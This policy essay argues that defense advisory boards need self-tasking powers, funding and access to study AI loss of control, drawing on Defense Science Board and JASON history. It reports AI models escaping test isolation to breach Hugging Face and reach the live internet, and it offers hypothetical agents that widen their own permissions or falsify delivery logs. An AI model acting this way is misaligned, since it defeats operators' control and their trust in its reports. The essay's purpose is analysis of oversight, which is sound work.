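# Self-tasking authority: how an advisory body could raise AI loss-of-control questions that no sponsor asked

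## Why a loss-of-control question may go unasked

Governments get much of their scientific advice from outside panels of professors, engineers, retired officers and company researchers, who study a question part-time and write a report on it. In the United States, the agency that will receive the report usually picks the question. This works well when the agency knows what worries it, but less well for dangers that nobody there has thought to ask about or that somebody there would rather leave alone. One such danger may be that an AI system in government use escapes the control of the people who run it.

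A body has self-tasking authority if it can open a study that no one requested. Other arrangements can serve some of the same purpose, such as a standing legal duty to monitor a subject, an order from Congress, or the independence of an inspector general (an official inside an agency with legal authority to investigate it without being asked). The way a study normally comes about helps show why any of these might be necessary.

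### An ordinary study, from request to report

Suppose an under secretary at the Pentagon wants to know whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could plan deliveries of spare parts faster than her staff. Her office is the sponsor, which means it commissions, pays for and receives the study. She signs a memo instructing a science board to look into the question. This instruction is called the tasking, and it comes with terms of reference, a page or two that set the study's questions, limits, deadline and recipient. Under her terms, the board must estimate how much time and money the agents would save, consider only software already under contract, and report to her within nine months.

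Some of the delivery plans are classified, so the board members who read them must hold security clearances. A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for the job, and a board member would naturally cite the tasking to show that need. The under secretary's memo therefore gives the board its subject and gives its members grounds for seeing the classified plans.

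The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, governs most federal advisory committees. A committee under the act needs a charter stating its purpose and a membership balanced in its points of view. It must announce its meetings and open them to the public, unless the agency closes them for a reason such as secrecy. A federal employee must call each meeting or approve it in advance, and for most committees that employee also approves the agenda. Congress wanted to keep private interests from steering policy out of public view, but the agenda rule also means that these committees cannot formally meet on a subject the agency won't put on the agenda.

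In the spare-parts example, the board hears from the logistics command and two vendors, drafts its findings, and delivers them on time. During this work, one member notices in the records that the planning agent has twice given itself access to a database it had no permission to use. The terms of reference cover only time and money. She can add a footnote or mention it to the under secretary, who may well widen the tasking on the spot, as many sponsors would. If the under secretary doesn't, the board takes the matter no further, even though nobody has suppressed it.

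The imagined board follows the more familiar pattern, but some bodies have worked differently. For example, JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise on defense, once had more say over its own topics.

### What the member may have seen

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Either can occur without the other. Engineers can switch off a misaligned chatbot, and an agency could lose control of an aligned system by building so much on it that no one is willing to turn it off. Researchers worry most about the combination, because correcting a misaligned system would frustrate its unintended aim, and a capable system might act to avoid correction.

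Loss of control can be confused with three more familiar problems: unreliability, misuse and attack. An unreliable planning agent sends tires to the wrong base because it misreads a table. In a case of misuse, a clerk tells the agent to divert fuel to a cousin's company, and it obeys. In an attack, a foreign intelligence service hides instructions in a supplier's invoice, and the agent follows them. A misaligned agent might learn, because its training rewarded on-time deliveries, to record late deliveries as on time and edit the log that would reveal this. In this case the software is working, the users are honest and no outsider is involved. More testing helps with unreliability, access rules with misuse, and network defense with attack. A misaligned agent could get past all three safeguards, particularly if it behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

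Real incidents are harder to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a hacking exercise that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had run on its models. The testers told the models that they had no internet access and set them to attack a made-up target. What happened was mostly a human mistake, because someone had misconfigured the test so that the models could reach the real internet, where the target happened to share its name with a real domain.

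In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of those at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and it counts the episode there as misaligned activity. It also traced the models' actions to their attempts to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models were therefore pursuing the goal the testers had set, but by means that no one had authorized. This could be called misalignment or very persistent obedience. OpenAI's investigators found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior, which favors calling it misalignment.

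OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. A second pause followed a month later. On September 20, a research model in a training run found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot service. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's statement: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run.

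OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed training on October 1 with extra safeguards, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report on KSL. Later that month, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

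Neither episode was a full loss of control. Staff halted the September run, closed the gap and started again. But the people best placed to check a containment assumption had got it wrong, and a model found the error by itself.

In September OpenAI was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond what users asked of them while searching federal websites, according to an Associated Press report on KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The military already relies on commercial models of this general kind. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of authorized suppliers of frontier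 AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. These events don't show that a fielded military system is misaligned, but they make loss of control a reasonable question for a defense adviser to raise.

### Why an agency might not ask

The simplest explanation is that nobody in particular is responsible for the question. On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the governing policy for AI in defense and intelligence. It requires agencies to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the opposite of loss of control, so the subject falls within official policy.

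The work, however, is divided among several offices. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency were to write a joint strategy for AI risk within 120 days, in coordination with three other departments. A separate clause told two of those officials and the National Security Agency to standardize test methods. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not identify an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. That is a little harsh, given the named officials and deadlines, but it is hard to find an official who is responsible for the risk itself rather than for particular tasks.

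The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" also has a gap. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, and its examples are malfunctions and hostile attacks. An agent that pursues the wrong goal very competently fits the definition only under a broad reading. An official who sorts incidents by this definition could file the spare-parts agent's behavior as a permissions bug and not investigate further.

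A loss-of-control question can go unasked without anyone intending it, because large governments divide work among offices and each office can believe that another is handling the question.

Officials may also leave the question unasked because a study could delay deployment. In a January strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Secretary called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and ordered monthly reporting on deployment speed for the department's priority AI projects. He listed testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". A program manager under those orders has a reason not to commission a study that might recommend waiting. The Secretary also wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", a phrase he did not define. An official who sincerely believes that an adversary will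 field its systems first could reasonably conclude that a speculative inquiry is not worth six months. Outsiders could not tell whether an official held that belief or was only protecting a schedule.

A question may also go unasked because the laboratory and the classified user each hold information that the other can't easily see. The laboratory knows how it trained a model and what went wrong during training. The user knows which tools the model can reach, what orders it receives and how it behaves on a secret network. Even one company may have incomplete information about its own models. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run or use of a model with tools. According to the headline of the Axios report, the company saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If a laboratory can miss the significance of its own records, a logistics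 office that has never seen them can hardly be blamed for not asking about them.

Finally, officials may think the risk is remote. They could point out that the Hugging Face break-in happened in a laboratory, in tests that asked models to hack, with safeguards deliberately reduced. A system that schedules deliveries under ordinary safeguards is very different. The counterargument is that the gap between laboratory and field is shrinking, since a 30-day deadline leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves in its new surroundings. The September incident also began with a search task, which is close to everyday office work.

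It is also possible that someone has asked the question and the answer is secret. The June memorandum provided for a classified annex. In August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on safety measures that the administration and AI companies were developing in secret. The details of a voluntary federal review process were also not public when Axios covered it in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The absence of a published study is therefore weak evidence that no study exists.

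These documents do not show which explanation is the main one, and it would be a mistake to assume the worst. But the remedy depends on the reason. An office that overlooked the question will probably welcome a suggestion from its advisers, in which case an informal word is enough. Formal powers are useful when the office has rejected the suggestion or has not responded to it.

### Four things a body needs

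To pursue a question no one asked, an advisory body needs authority to open the study, money not tied to another question, access to the relevant people and data, and the right to deliver the result to someone who must respond. In the earlier example, the board member who noticed the agent using a database without permission might want to find out whether it could get around its other limits too, but the under secretary has not replied to her note.

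If the board has no authority to task itself, she is unlikely to get her question studied. The board's charter lets it study matters that the under secretary refers to it, and the under secretary has not referred this one. The federal employee who approves the agenda follows the charter and leaves her item off, though he may sympathize.

Even with the authority to choose its own questions, the board could not pay for this study, which needs a few staff and a contractor to rerun the agent on a copy of the network. All of the board's funds come through task orders, each of which pays for one defined piece of work, and no order covers this study. Charging the cost to the spare-parts study would be improper. Block funding would solve the problem, because it supports a body for a period of work without tying the money to particular questions.

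Now suppose that the board has authority and money but lacks access. Every member has a security clearance, but the logistics command decides that none of them needs the agent's activity logs, since the spare-parts study is over. The vendor regards its training records as trade secrets and has no obligation to share them. The members could still write a paper, possibly a useful one, from public accounts of the OpenAI incidents, but they could not determine whether this agent reached the database by accident or had learned to widen its own permissions.

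In the last version, the board gets the logs and the records and finds that the agent had learned exactly that. It sends a classified report to the under secretary's office, where no one is required to answer it. The members cannot take the report to a newspaper, and they have no recognized way to bring it to another official or to Congress. The agent is still running after the inquiry ends. The board has no named recipient who must reply in writing by a set date. Such a recipient could refuse and give reasons, since the board only advises and officials decide, but would have to read the report and put their name to the decision.

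Congress or a department head can grant self-tasking authority with a sentence in a charter. But a study also needs money, access and a reply, which depend on other people's continued cooperation. An agency can withhold any of them without having to say that it opposes the study.

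## How a sponsor's question limits what a board can find

The board in the spare-parts example is modeled on the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon on technical problems from 1956 until early 2026. By 2010 it described its job as handling tasks "referred to it by formal direction", according to *Defense Science Board to Review Basic Research* (2010), an item from the American Institute of Physics' news service.

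On January 29, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board. Defense One (2026) reported that the innovation board had brought business leaders into the Pentagon, which adopted the board's proposals for large-scale cloud computing and for a list of AI ethics principles. The science board had mostly written reports on specific problems, such as how to reform testing. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War described the merger as a move away from an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups".

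### Two charters and one added word

Neither the Defense Science Board's charter nor the merged board's gives members a way to start a study. The *DSB Charter*, filed on May 6, 2022, confined the board to work done "in response to specific tasks" from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The charter of the merged Science, Technology and Innovation Board, filed on February 25, 2026, lists the same three officials but changes the wording to "specific, written tasks".

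The added word probably changes little, because under secretaries already put the board's tasks into signed memos. It could matter for informal requests. Under the old wording, an under secretary who phoned the chair and said "look into those log entries too" had arguably given the board a task. Now someone has to put the request in writing, which also helps the members, because they can show it to a command that doubts their need to see the logs.

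The new charter also omits the 2022 charter's requirement that the board "ensure the identification of new technologies and new applications of technology". That clause came closest to a duty to look ahead, though it concerned opportunities more than dangers and followed a sentence that limited the board to its tasks. The permitted subjects in both charters include "other topics of special interest" to the department, which could easily cover loss of control if one of the three officials sent the question.

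### The sponsor's other controls

The under secretary chooses the topic of each study in its terms of reference, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website. Under FACA, a federal officer controls the board's meetings and agendas, must attend every meeting in full, and can adjourn a meeting if the officer decides that doing so is in the public interest.

The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary approves each member for one to four years, subject to annual renewal, and may change the membership to suit the work assigned. This flexibility makes sense for a board that studies missiles one year and software the next. A department could also use it to drop a member who kept raising unwelcome subjects, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason was behind a change.

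Most of the detailed work happens in subcommittees, which an official must set up in writing. Subcommittees and their members report only to the full board and may not report directly to a federal official, even orally. This rule stops a few members from presenting their own views as the board's. It also means that a subcommittee's warning has to wait for a place on an agenda that the federal officer approves.

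Another rule bars the board from advising on individual purchases. A general question about whether AI agents stay within their permissions would comply, but a question about one vendor's agent might not if it came just before the department renewed the contract.

Finally, the charter lapses after two years unless the department renews it, and the department can interrupt work before then. A task force on the defense industrial base met from May 2020 to January 2021, and then the department paused it during a review ordered by the Secretary. New terms of reference from the Defense Science Board later changed its focus. Nothing suggests the department was trying to silence that group in particular, but the members had no power to continue without the department.

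These controls apply to the questions much more than to the answers. The charter calls for members to use their own best judgment, and if a sponsor asks a board whether a program is failing, the board may well say that it is.

A board under this kind of charter can also monitor a danger for years if an official sets it up to do so. One of the old board's permanent subcommittees gave "continuous, independent technical and programmatic advice" on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Defense Science Board's *Current Studies*. The 2026 charter lists two permanent subcommittees, on strategic options and innovation, and neither has a comparable duty for nuclear weapons or AI. The nuclear work may continue elsewhere in the department.

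The merged board's early work was, as usual, assigned to it. When the Department of War announced a second round of members, bringing the total to 33, it said they would begin with a congressionally required study of a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll and would also look at software delivery. *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the Federal Register notice for the board's May meeting, listed three ten-hour days on Kwajalein and no other study.

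### The 2023 request on generative AI

The old board did receive a request about AI that came close to control. The Defense Science Board's two-page *Terms of Reference* (2023) on generative AI is dated October 4, and small choices of wording in it greatly affected what the task force could ask.

The under secretary began by defining generative AI as machine learning that takes text prompts and produces "text, images, or other objects". This definition describes a 2023 chatbot fairly well, but it less clearly covers an agent that works for hours and changes files.

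In the next lines, the sponsor has already decided that the department "will need to" draw on private companies' advances, develop its own systems and counter those of its adversaries. The task force could therefore advise on how to adopt the technology, but a finding that some military uses should wait would have gone against that premise. The main instruction was to recommend ways to improve the department's capabilities and resilience and to reduce its "vulnerabilities and susceptibility to adversary actions", and it named no source of danger except an adversary.

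The task force was to consider five topics "at a minimum". The first was which AI technologies suit military use and how the department could better track what companies are developing. A member might have asked whether the companies can control what they sell, but the under secretary seems to have wanted something closer to a list of technologies to acquire.

The second was vulnerabilities "from warfighting, reliability, and security perspectives". A misaligned agent that edits its own logs is neither an error nor an intruder, so a reliability engineer and a security engineer could each leave the problem to the other.

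The third topic was how to keep the systems secure and ensure that generative AI "does not cause unintended harm". This phrase leaves more room for loss-of-control questions than any other in the document. It covers a misaligned agent that sends ammunition to the wrong place and conceals it, because nobody in the department intended the harm. The task force could therefore have studied whether an agent might learn during training to hide its failures, whether tests would catch an agent that behaves well only when watched, and whether operators could stop one in time.

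"Harm", however, suggests damage that has happened or is about to happen, and an agent that quietly collects passwords it doesn't need has not yet harmed anyone. The under secretary asked how to ensure safety, so a list of safeguards would have been a complete answer, even without an estimate of how likely they are to fail against a system that works around them. No natural reading of the phrase covers whether a command could still operate without an agent after reorganizing its work around it, or what evidence should be enough to halt a deployment.

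The last two topics were how generative AI could speed up the development and fielding of new technology, and how it could make the under secretary's own organization more efficient.

The phrase "at a minimum" let the task force add topics but gave it no extra time or access. The work could last no more than 12 months. The board's staff could request information from defense offices, but each request had to be consistent with the terms of reference, so a command could object to a request that served an added question only loosely related to the listed ones. The memo also placed no obligation on AI companies, which hold the training records. These limits were not specific to AI, since the Defense Science Board's *ToR DSB Study on Nuclear Survivability of the Joint Force* (2024) has the same 12-month limit and nearly the same reporting rules.

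This study's listed topics left room for a good deal about loss of control but didn't require any mention of it, so whether the study covered it could depend on whether the chair cared about it.

The task force finished its study. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Reports* lists a final briefing dated February 2025, sixteen months after the memo, but only holders of a government-issued access card can open it. In June 2025, this was the only study from the 2020s on the list with no public version or summary. Even the secret studies of homeland air defense and satellite navigation had public summaries. The board warns on the same page that posting can be slow, so a summary may have appeared later.

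The department had good reason to restrict a document about weaknesses in its own AI, and the restriction is not a sign that it buried a warning. But it keeps outsiders from learning whether the task force read "unintended harm" broadly or narrowly. The Department of Defense (2024) did publish a summary of the work of a separate internal effort, Task Force Lima. The first of that group's five objectives was to accelerate promising generative AI projects.

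### What the Pentagon asked JASON in 2016

Seven years before that memo, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering had raised the question of control much more directly in commissioning a study from JASON, the group of academic advisers, which by then worked on questions sent by sponsors. JASON produced *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can.

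The assistant secretary's office hoped to build such machines. In its statement of work, the office noted that existing robots coped badly outside tidy, well-specified settings, and it asked JASON four questions. Two were about whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence requires. A third was whether neuroscience could help design systems that users trust and that understand users' goals. For the fourth, the office cited a 2015 open letter on AI, whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents had enough "built-in security and control to ensure that these systems do what we want".

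JASON answered the fourth question directly in two sentences, saying that verification of AI agents was "at present, immature" and that the department could help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline. The body of the report goes much further. In one experiment it describes, a neural network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then calculated which small changes to the image would push the network most directly toward answering "gibbon", and added them as a faint pattern. A person would still see a panda, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

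JASON argued that such errors were unavoidable. A network with millions or billions of learned parameters divides up a space of inputs too large to search, so some pockets of that space will always produce wrong answers. The network's full range of responses was therefore "unknowable". JASON called the lack of verification a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. It advised testers to probe beyond expected behavior and suggested placing a neural network inside a larger system whose other components supervise it.

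These warnings were mostly about unreliability and attack, but they are also relevant to misalignment. Testers who can't search all of a system's behavior could miss an unintended aim, just as they could miss a panda image that the system misclassifies.

In the same report, JASON dismissed the larger fear of existential threats from AI, writing that to most computer scientists these supposed threats "seem at best uninformed". JASON reasoned that the warnings came from AGI, a small field that had made little progress, while the rapid advances were in techniques for narrow tasks. It described existing autonomous weapons as "not even a small step" toward machines that set their own goals. It also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause to think AI "an imminent threat to humankind".

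### What has changed since 2017

JASON's reasoning depended on a distinction between neural networks, which were improving fast, and general, goal-directed machines, which were not. The distinction did not last, because neural networks turned out to be the route to general-purpose systems. As an example of something far beyond the machines of its day, JASON presented a photograph of a street musician and asked whether a passerby would leave a tip. Ordinary chatbots now routinely discuss such questions. JASON did allow that a large enough data set might make this possible.

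Part of its distinction is still useful. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did not need goals of their own to do it.

Government sponsors have since taken up both halves of the report. The Air Force asked the National Academies to examine whether its test center could rigorously evaluate AI, which led to *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023). According to ABC 17 News, a report by the company Gladstone AI for the US government described private concern inside AI laboratories that they might "lose control" of their own systems.

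Not everyone accepts this shift. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) still calls existential risks "speculative" and argues that AI technologists use them, along with talk of an arms race, to discard safety thresholds that older critical systems had to meet. A reader who agrees would say that JASON was right to care more about verification and that the department should have listened to its advice on that.

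### Did the question produce the answer?

JASON went beyond its sponsor's question to offer reassurance when it dismissed existential threats. The assistant secretary's office had cited the open letter and asked about control, but it had not asked for a verdict on threats to humanity. Because the request did raise the subject, narrow wording does not explain the dismissal.

Scientific opinion explains the verdict better. The panel had heard from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about the control of advanced AI, so it had been exposed to the argument. Its view of the timing was common. Steven Aftergood, who publicized the report at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that a robot revolt was "still somewhere far over the horizon". Even Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the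 near term, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

But a more cautious conclusion was available at the time. The White House held a workshop on AI safety and control in June 2016, the month in which JASON's briefings began. In October it published a report by a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about advanced AI for years, welcomed the result as "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Most experts in 2016 thought the danger was distant, but they could think so without calling concern about it uninformed, and a differently chosen panel might have avoided the word.

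The wording of the request did affect other parts of the study. The request covered unclassified basic research, and JASON heard nothing about the department's own development programs, so it had no chance to notice a real system misbehaving. The first two questions were about progress to date, and JASON could honestly answer "no" to both. If the sponsor had asked which developments should cause concern and who should watch for them, JASON could have answered in 2017 without believing that the danger was near, and the answer would have been useful for years.

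The assignment also ended with the report. Aftergood told Motherboard that JASON's reports exist only because the department asks and pays for them. JASON would have needed a new request to revise its judgment when the field changed. If it had been able to choose its own questions, it probably still would not have been alarmed about AI in 2017, but its members could have returned to the subject a few years later without waiting for a sponsor.

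### Widening a question informally

The easiest time to widen a question is before the sponsor signs it. A chair who sees a draft can suggest adding a line about whether operators could lose control of the system, and a busy under secretary may welcome the help. The 2026 charter requires a written task from an official, but it does not stop the chair from proposing one.

Once a study has started, members can read its broad phrases generously, as the generative AI task force could have done with "unintended harm". They can ask to hear from particular experts, though the sponsor has some influence here too. JASON thanked an official in the sponsor's office for arranging its briefings, but Russell was still among the speakers. Members can also use the final report to recommend another study, which at least puts the question to the sponsor in writing.

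Some assignments are broader than others. According to a Federal Register notice, the old board was due to vote in October 2024 on a product called "National Security Challenges for 2025 and Beyond", a title that could cover almost any danger. The board's subcommittee on strategic options had an open-ended list of topics, but the under secretary decided whether to add any.

People outside the board can also try to raise a question. The Federal Register notice for the May 2026 meeting invited anyone to send the board a written statement at any time, so a university researcher could raise loss of control by email. The board would not have to act on the statement. Because every statement becomes a public document, a member with classified evidence could not use this route.

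The ban on direct reporting makes it harder for the people most likely to have informal warnings to pass them on. If the member in the spare-parts example had been working on a subcommittee of the real board, the charter would have barred her from sending her note to the under secretary. She would have had to persuade the chair to put it before the full board.

All of these methods work best with a sponsor who hadn't thought of the question. A reluctant sponsor can easily block them. For example, the under secretary can strike the chair's added line from the draft before signing it, and the charter doesn't require an explanation.

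## JASON: from choosing its own topics to working by task order

A reluctant sponsor has less power over advisers who already have money and can pick their own subjects. JASON, the group that wrote the Pentagon's 2017 report on AI, worked that way in the 1960s. Its members listened to officials, chose what interested them and spent a summer studying it. Today an agency has to order and pay for each JASON study.

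JASON began in January 1960, when about 20 physicists got together to advise the government on nuclear matters (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the founders, named the group after the hero of the Greek myth. By 2011 it had 30 to 40 members, most of them prominent academics and all with top-secret clearances, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California.

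Only JASON's leaders can invite a scientist to join, and members may stay as long as they like unless those leaders ask them to leave. Defense officials therefore can't remove an awkward member, though they could on the department's science board. In JASON's early years, officials also had little control over which subjects it studied.

### A yearly block of money

In the 1960s, JASON got its money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon office now called DARPA. ARPA set aside a sum for the group each year as block funding. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center under contract to the Pentagon, supplied staff and technical help.

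Seymour Deitchman described the yearly routine in *An Insider's Account*. He was on the institute's staff and had just spent two years running research for the Vietnam War at the Pentagon. During the academic year, officials briefed JASON on problems they thought scientists could help with and that the members had shown interest in. The members then decided what to work on over the summer. They had to run their topics past the department, because someone there had to arrange and authorize briefings. Deitchman never knew the department to turn a topic down, though he believed JASON and ARPA later argued about the group's autonomy.

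Officials still had influence under this arrangement. They chose what to brief the members on, which must have affected what the members thought of studying, and ARPA could presumably have cut the next year's funding. But officials could not stop a study just by not asking for it. They had to refuse a request from scientists whose advice the Pentagon valued.

### The summer of 1966

Early in 1966 many JASON members were troubled by the bombing of North Vietnam, which seemed to have no end and no clear result. They wanted to spend the summer looking for a way out. George Kistiakowsky, a former science adviser to the president, helped them ask Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara whether he would welcome such a study, and he said yes. The members planned the work that spring in Massachusetts and did most of it at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

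As Deitchman remembered it, the study had three parts. One group of members examined whether the bombing and the wider war of attrition were working. A second group designed a barrier to stop men and supplies moving south. Four scientists, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, studied tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military targets on a battlefield.

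Dyson traced the nuclear study to a remark he heard at a cocktail party. In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, an interview recorded in 1998, he recalled General Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who was then advising President Johnson, saying "Wouldn't it be fun to drop a nuke once in a while" to see how the other side reacted. Dyson did not know whether Taylor was serious, but the remark "scared me to death", and he and three colleagues decided to do something about it. A 2003 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, words the remark slightly differently and attributes it to an unnamed Pentagon official.

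Weinberg remembered a rumor, but no party. In a commentary for the Nautilus Institute after the Pentagon released the study, he wrote that the members had heard that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons in Vietnam or Laos. In *What is JASON?*, he wrote that some of them were appalled. He immediately thought that nuclear weapons would make the war more destructive, set a terrible precedent, do little to help win and invite nuclear attacks on American bases. He admitted that none of this rested on careful analysis, "so we decided to do the analysis".

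The four left ethics out on purpose. Weinberg explained that moral arguments would have cast doubt on the group's impartiality, and that any Pentagon reader would have thought himself just as able to make ethical judgments. Dyson wanted a case that would stand up "from the most hard-boiled military point of view". In the published study, they said they wanted to keep to technical military analysis as far as possible and avoid political and moral judgments.

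### What the four scientists found

The result was *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a classified study by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues dated March 1967. They examined what American nuclear weapons could do to the enemy, then what would happen if the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with such weapons to strike back. They ruled out attacks on cities and the civilian economy, a limit they said they had set "arbitrarily".

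On the first point, they answered that the weapons would have too few good targets. In the war games they examined, each nuclear strike had caused about 100 enemy casualties on average. But the players had committed large forces to intense battles within a few days, and a real enemy moving in small groups under forest cover would be much harder to find. Dyson and colleagues cited an exercise in which the crew of a two-seat observation plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a missile site, and found none of the targets. The crew of a slower plane found only 31 percent.

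Bridges, airfields and missile sites were better targets. The mountain passes on the supply route through Laos were less promising than they first seemed. Large weapons could block forest trails for miles by knocking down the trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once". The four guessed how fast a man could cut through fallen trunks and estimated that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. Further strikes would then achieve much less, and the fallen trunks would shelter people from the blast. Replacing the existing bombing campaign against the North entirely with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

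American forces, on the other hand, were an excellent target because they were concentrated in 14 main bases. Dyson and his colleagues divided these into about 70 target areas packed with men, stores and vehicles. Guerrillas could get close to almost any base on foot. A coordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons would destroy nearly all American fighting capability in Vietnam. The four thought it more likely that only a few weapons would get through, but they still expected extremely high casualties. China could not supply enough weapons for a sustained campaign, but the Soviet Union could do so easily.

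The study ends by considering the effects outside Vietnam. If nuclear weapons worked for guerrillas there, other insurgents would try to get them, and a few of the weapons could close the Panama Canal. American first use would also cross a threshold that governments had respected since 1945. Dyson and colleagues went beyond military analysis and judged that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

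The study took four men a combined three months of work. They called it a beginning, described almost all its conclusions as tentative, and asked for professional experts to go further. It would have been a very small job for a government contract. Block funding suits work of this size because a few members can spend a few weeks on a worry without anyone first deciding that it deserves a budget.

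The four also had access that outsiders lacked. They used the Army's classified war games and secret papers on a bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding. In their acknowledgments they thanked Deitchman and another member of the institute's staff for "very substantial help".

### Whose idea was it?

Deitchman doubted that JASON would have volunteered for the nuclear topic unless people in government had been discussing it seriously. He had often heard officers say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass, a narrow route between North Vietnam and Laos that bombers had failed to shut. He thought that McNamara or his assistant secretary John McNaughton might have raised the idea when they agreed to support the summer study.

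In a February 2003 email interview with Peter Hayes, Deitchman gave the members more of the credit. He said all the summer's topics were autonomous "in a sense", because the members had set them after talking with McNamara. Asked whether McNamara had approved the nuclear topic, Deitchman preferred to say that McNamara had agreed to it, and guessed that McNamara had encouraged it. He accepted Hayes's suggestion that what the scientists wanted had coincided with what McNamara's office needed.

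None of these memories is very reliable. The men were looking back more than 30 years, and Weinberg had thought the study took place in 1967 until he saw the date on its cover. Deitchman warned readers about his own memory. He wrote that he was not involved in the nuclear study, although its authors had thanked him for his help. Dyson said a separate group, "JASON East", did the barrier work, while Deitchman placed it in the same summer program.

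The 1967 text slightly supports Dyson and Weinberg's account. In their statement of purpose, the four wrote that most people already thought using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would do more harm than good, but that a study seemed worthwhile because this opinion usually rested on intuition. They named no official who had asked for one. But a tactful adviser might have written the same paragraph if McNamara had privately suggested the study.

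The four scientists probably proposed the topic themselves, and senior officials either liked it or let it pass, which would reconcile the accounts. A group with clearances and block funding could turn an overheard remark into a classified analysis within a year. It is unknown whether the group could have done this against opposition, because nobody seems to have opposed it. McNamara had invited JASON to look at the war, and he may have welcomed a technical argument against an idea he disliked.

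### The conclusions they expected

Weinberg wrote that the analysis was honest but that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". If he had not expected them, he would not have helped to write the study, for ethical reasons that the study left out.

Letting advisers choose their own questions can bias the overall collection of studies, even if each study is honest. The scientists most likely to propose a study are those already worried about the subject, and they may drop a question if they expect a reassuring answer. A panel that chose to study whether military AI agents can escape control would probably include several people who believed that they can.

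Sponsors select their questions too, as the 2023 request on generative AI showed, but readers know roughly what a sponsor wants. A Pentagon reader of the 1967 study could not have known that Weinberg's ethical views had decided whether he took part. That reader could still check the military reasoning. An officer who thought that trails would take a year to clear could say so and redo the calculation.

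### From Santa Barbara to the Pentagon

On the last day of the summer program, each group briefed the rest of JASON. Deitchman had been uneasy about the casual talk of nuclear weapons, and he was struck by the main conclusion that the United States risked being hurt much more than its enemies. A week or so later the members briefed McNaughton, and about a week after that they met McNamara.

McNaughton was unhappy with the bombing study, not the nuclear one. The bombing group had found the data on casualties and infiltration too uncertain to show whether the United States was winning. As Deitchman told it, McNaughton complained that the scientists had failed to prove the strategy was a winning one, instead of concluding that he should rethink it.

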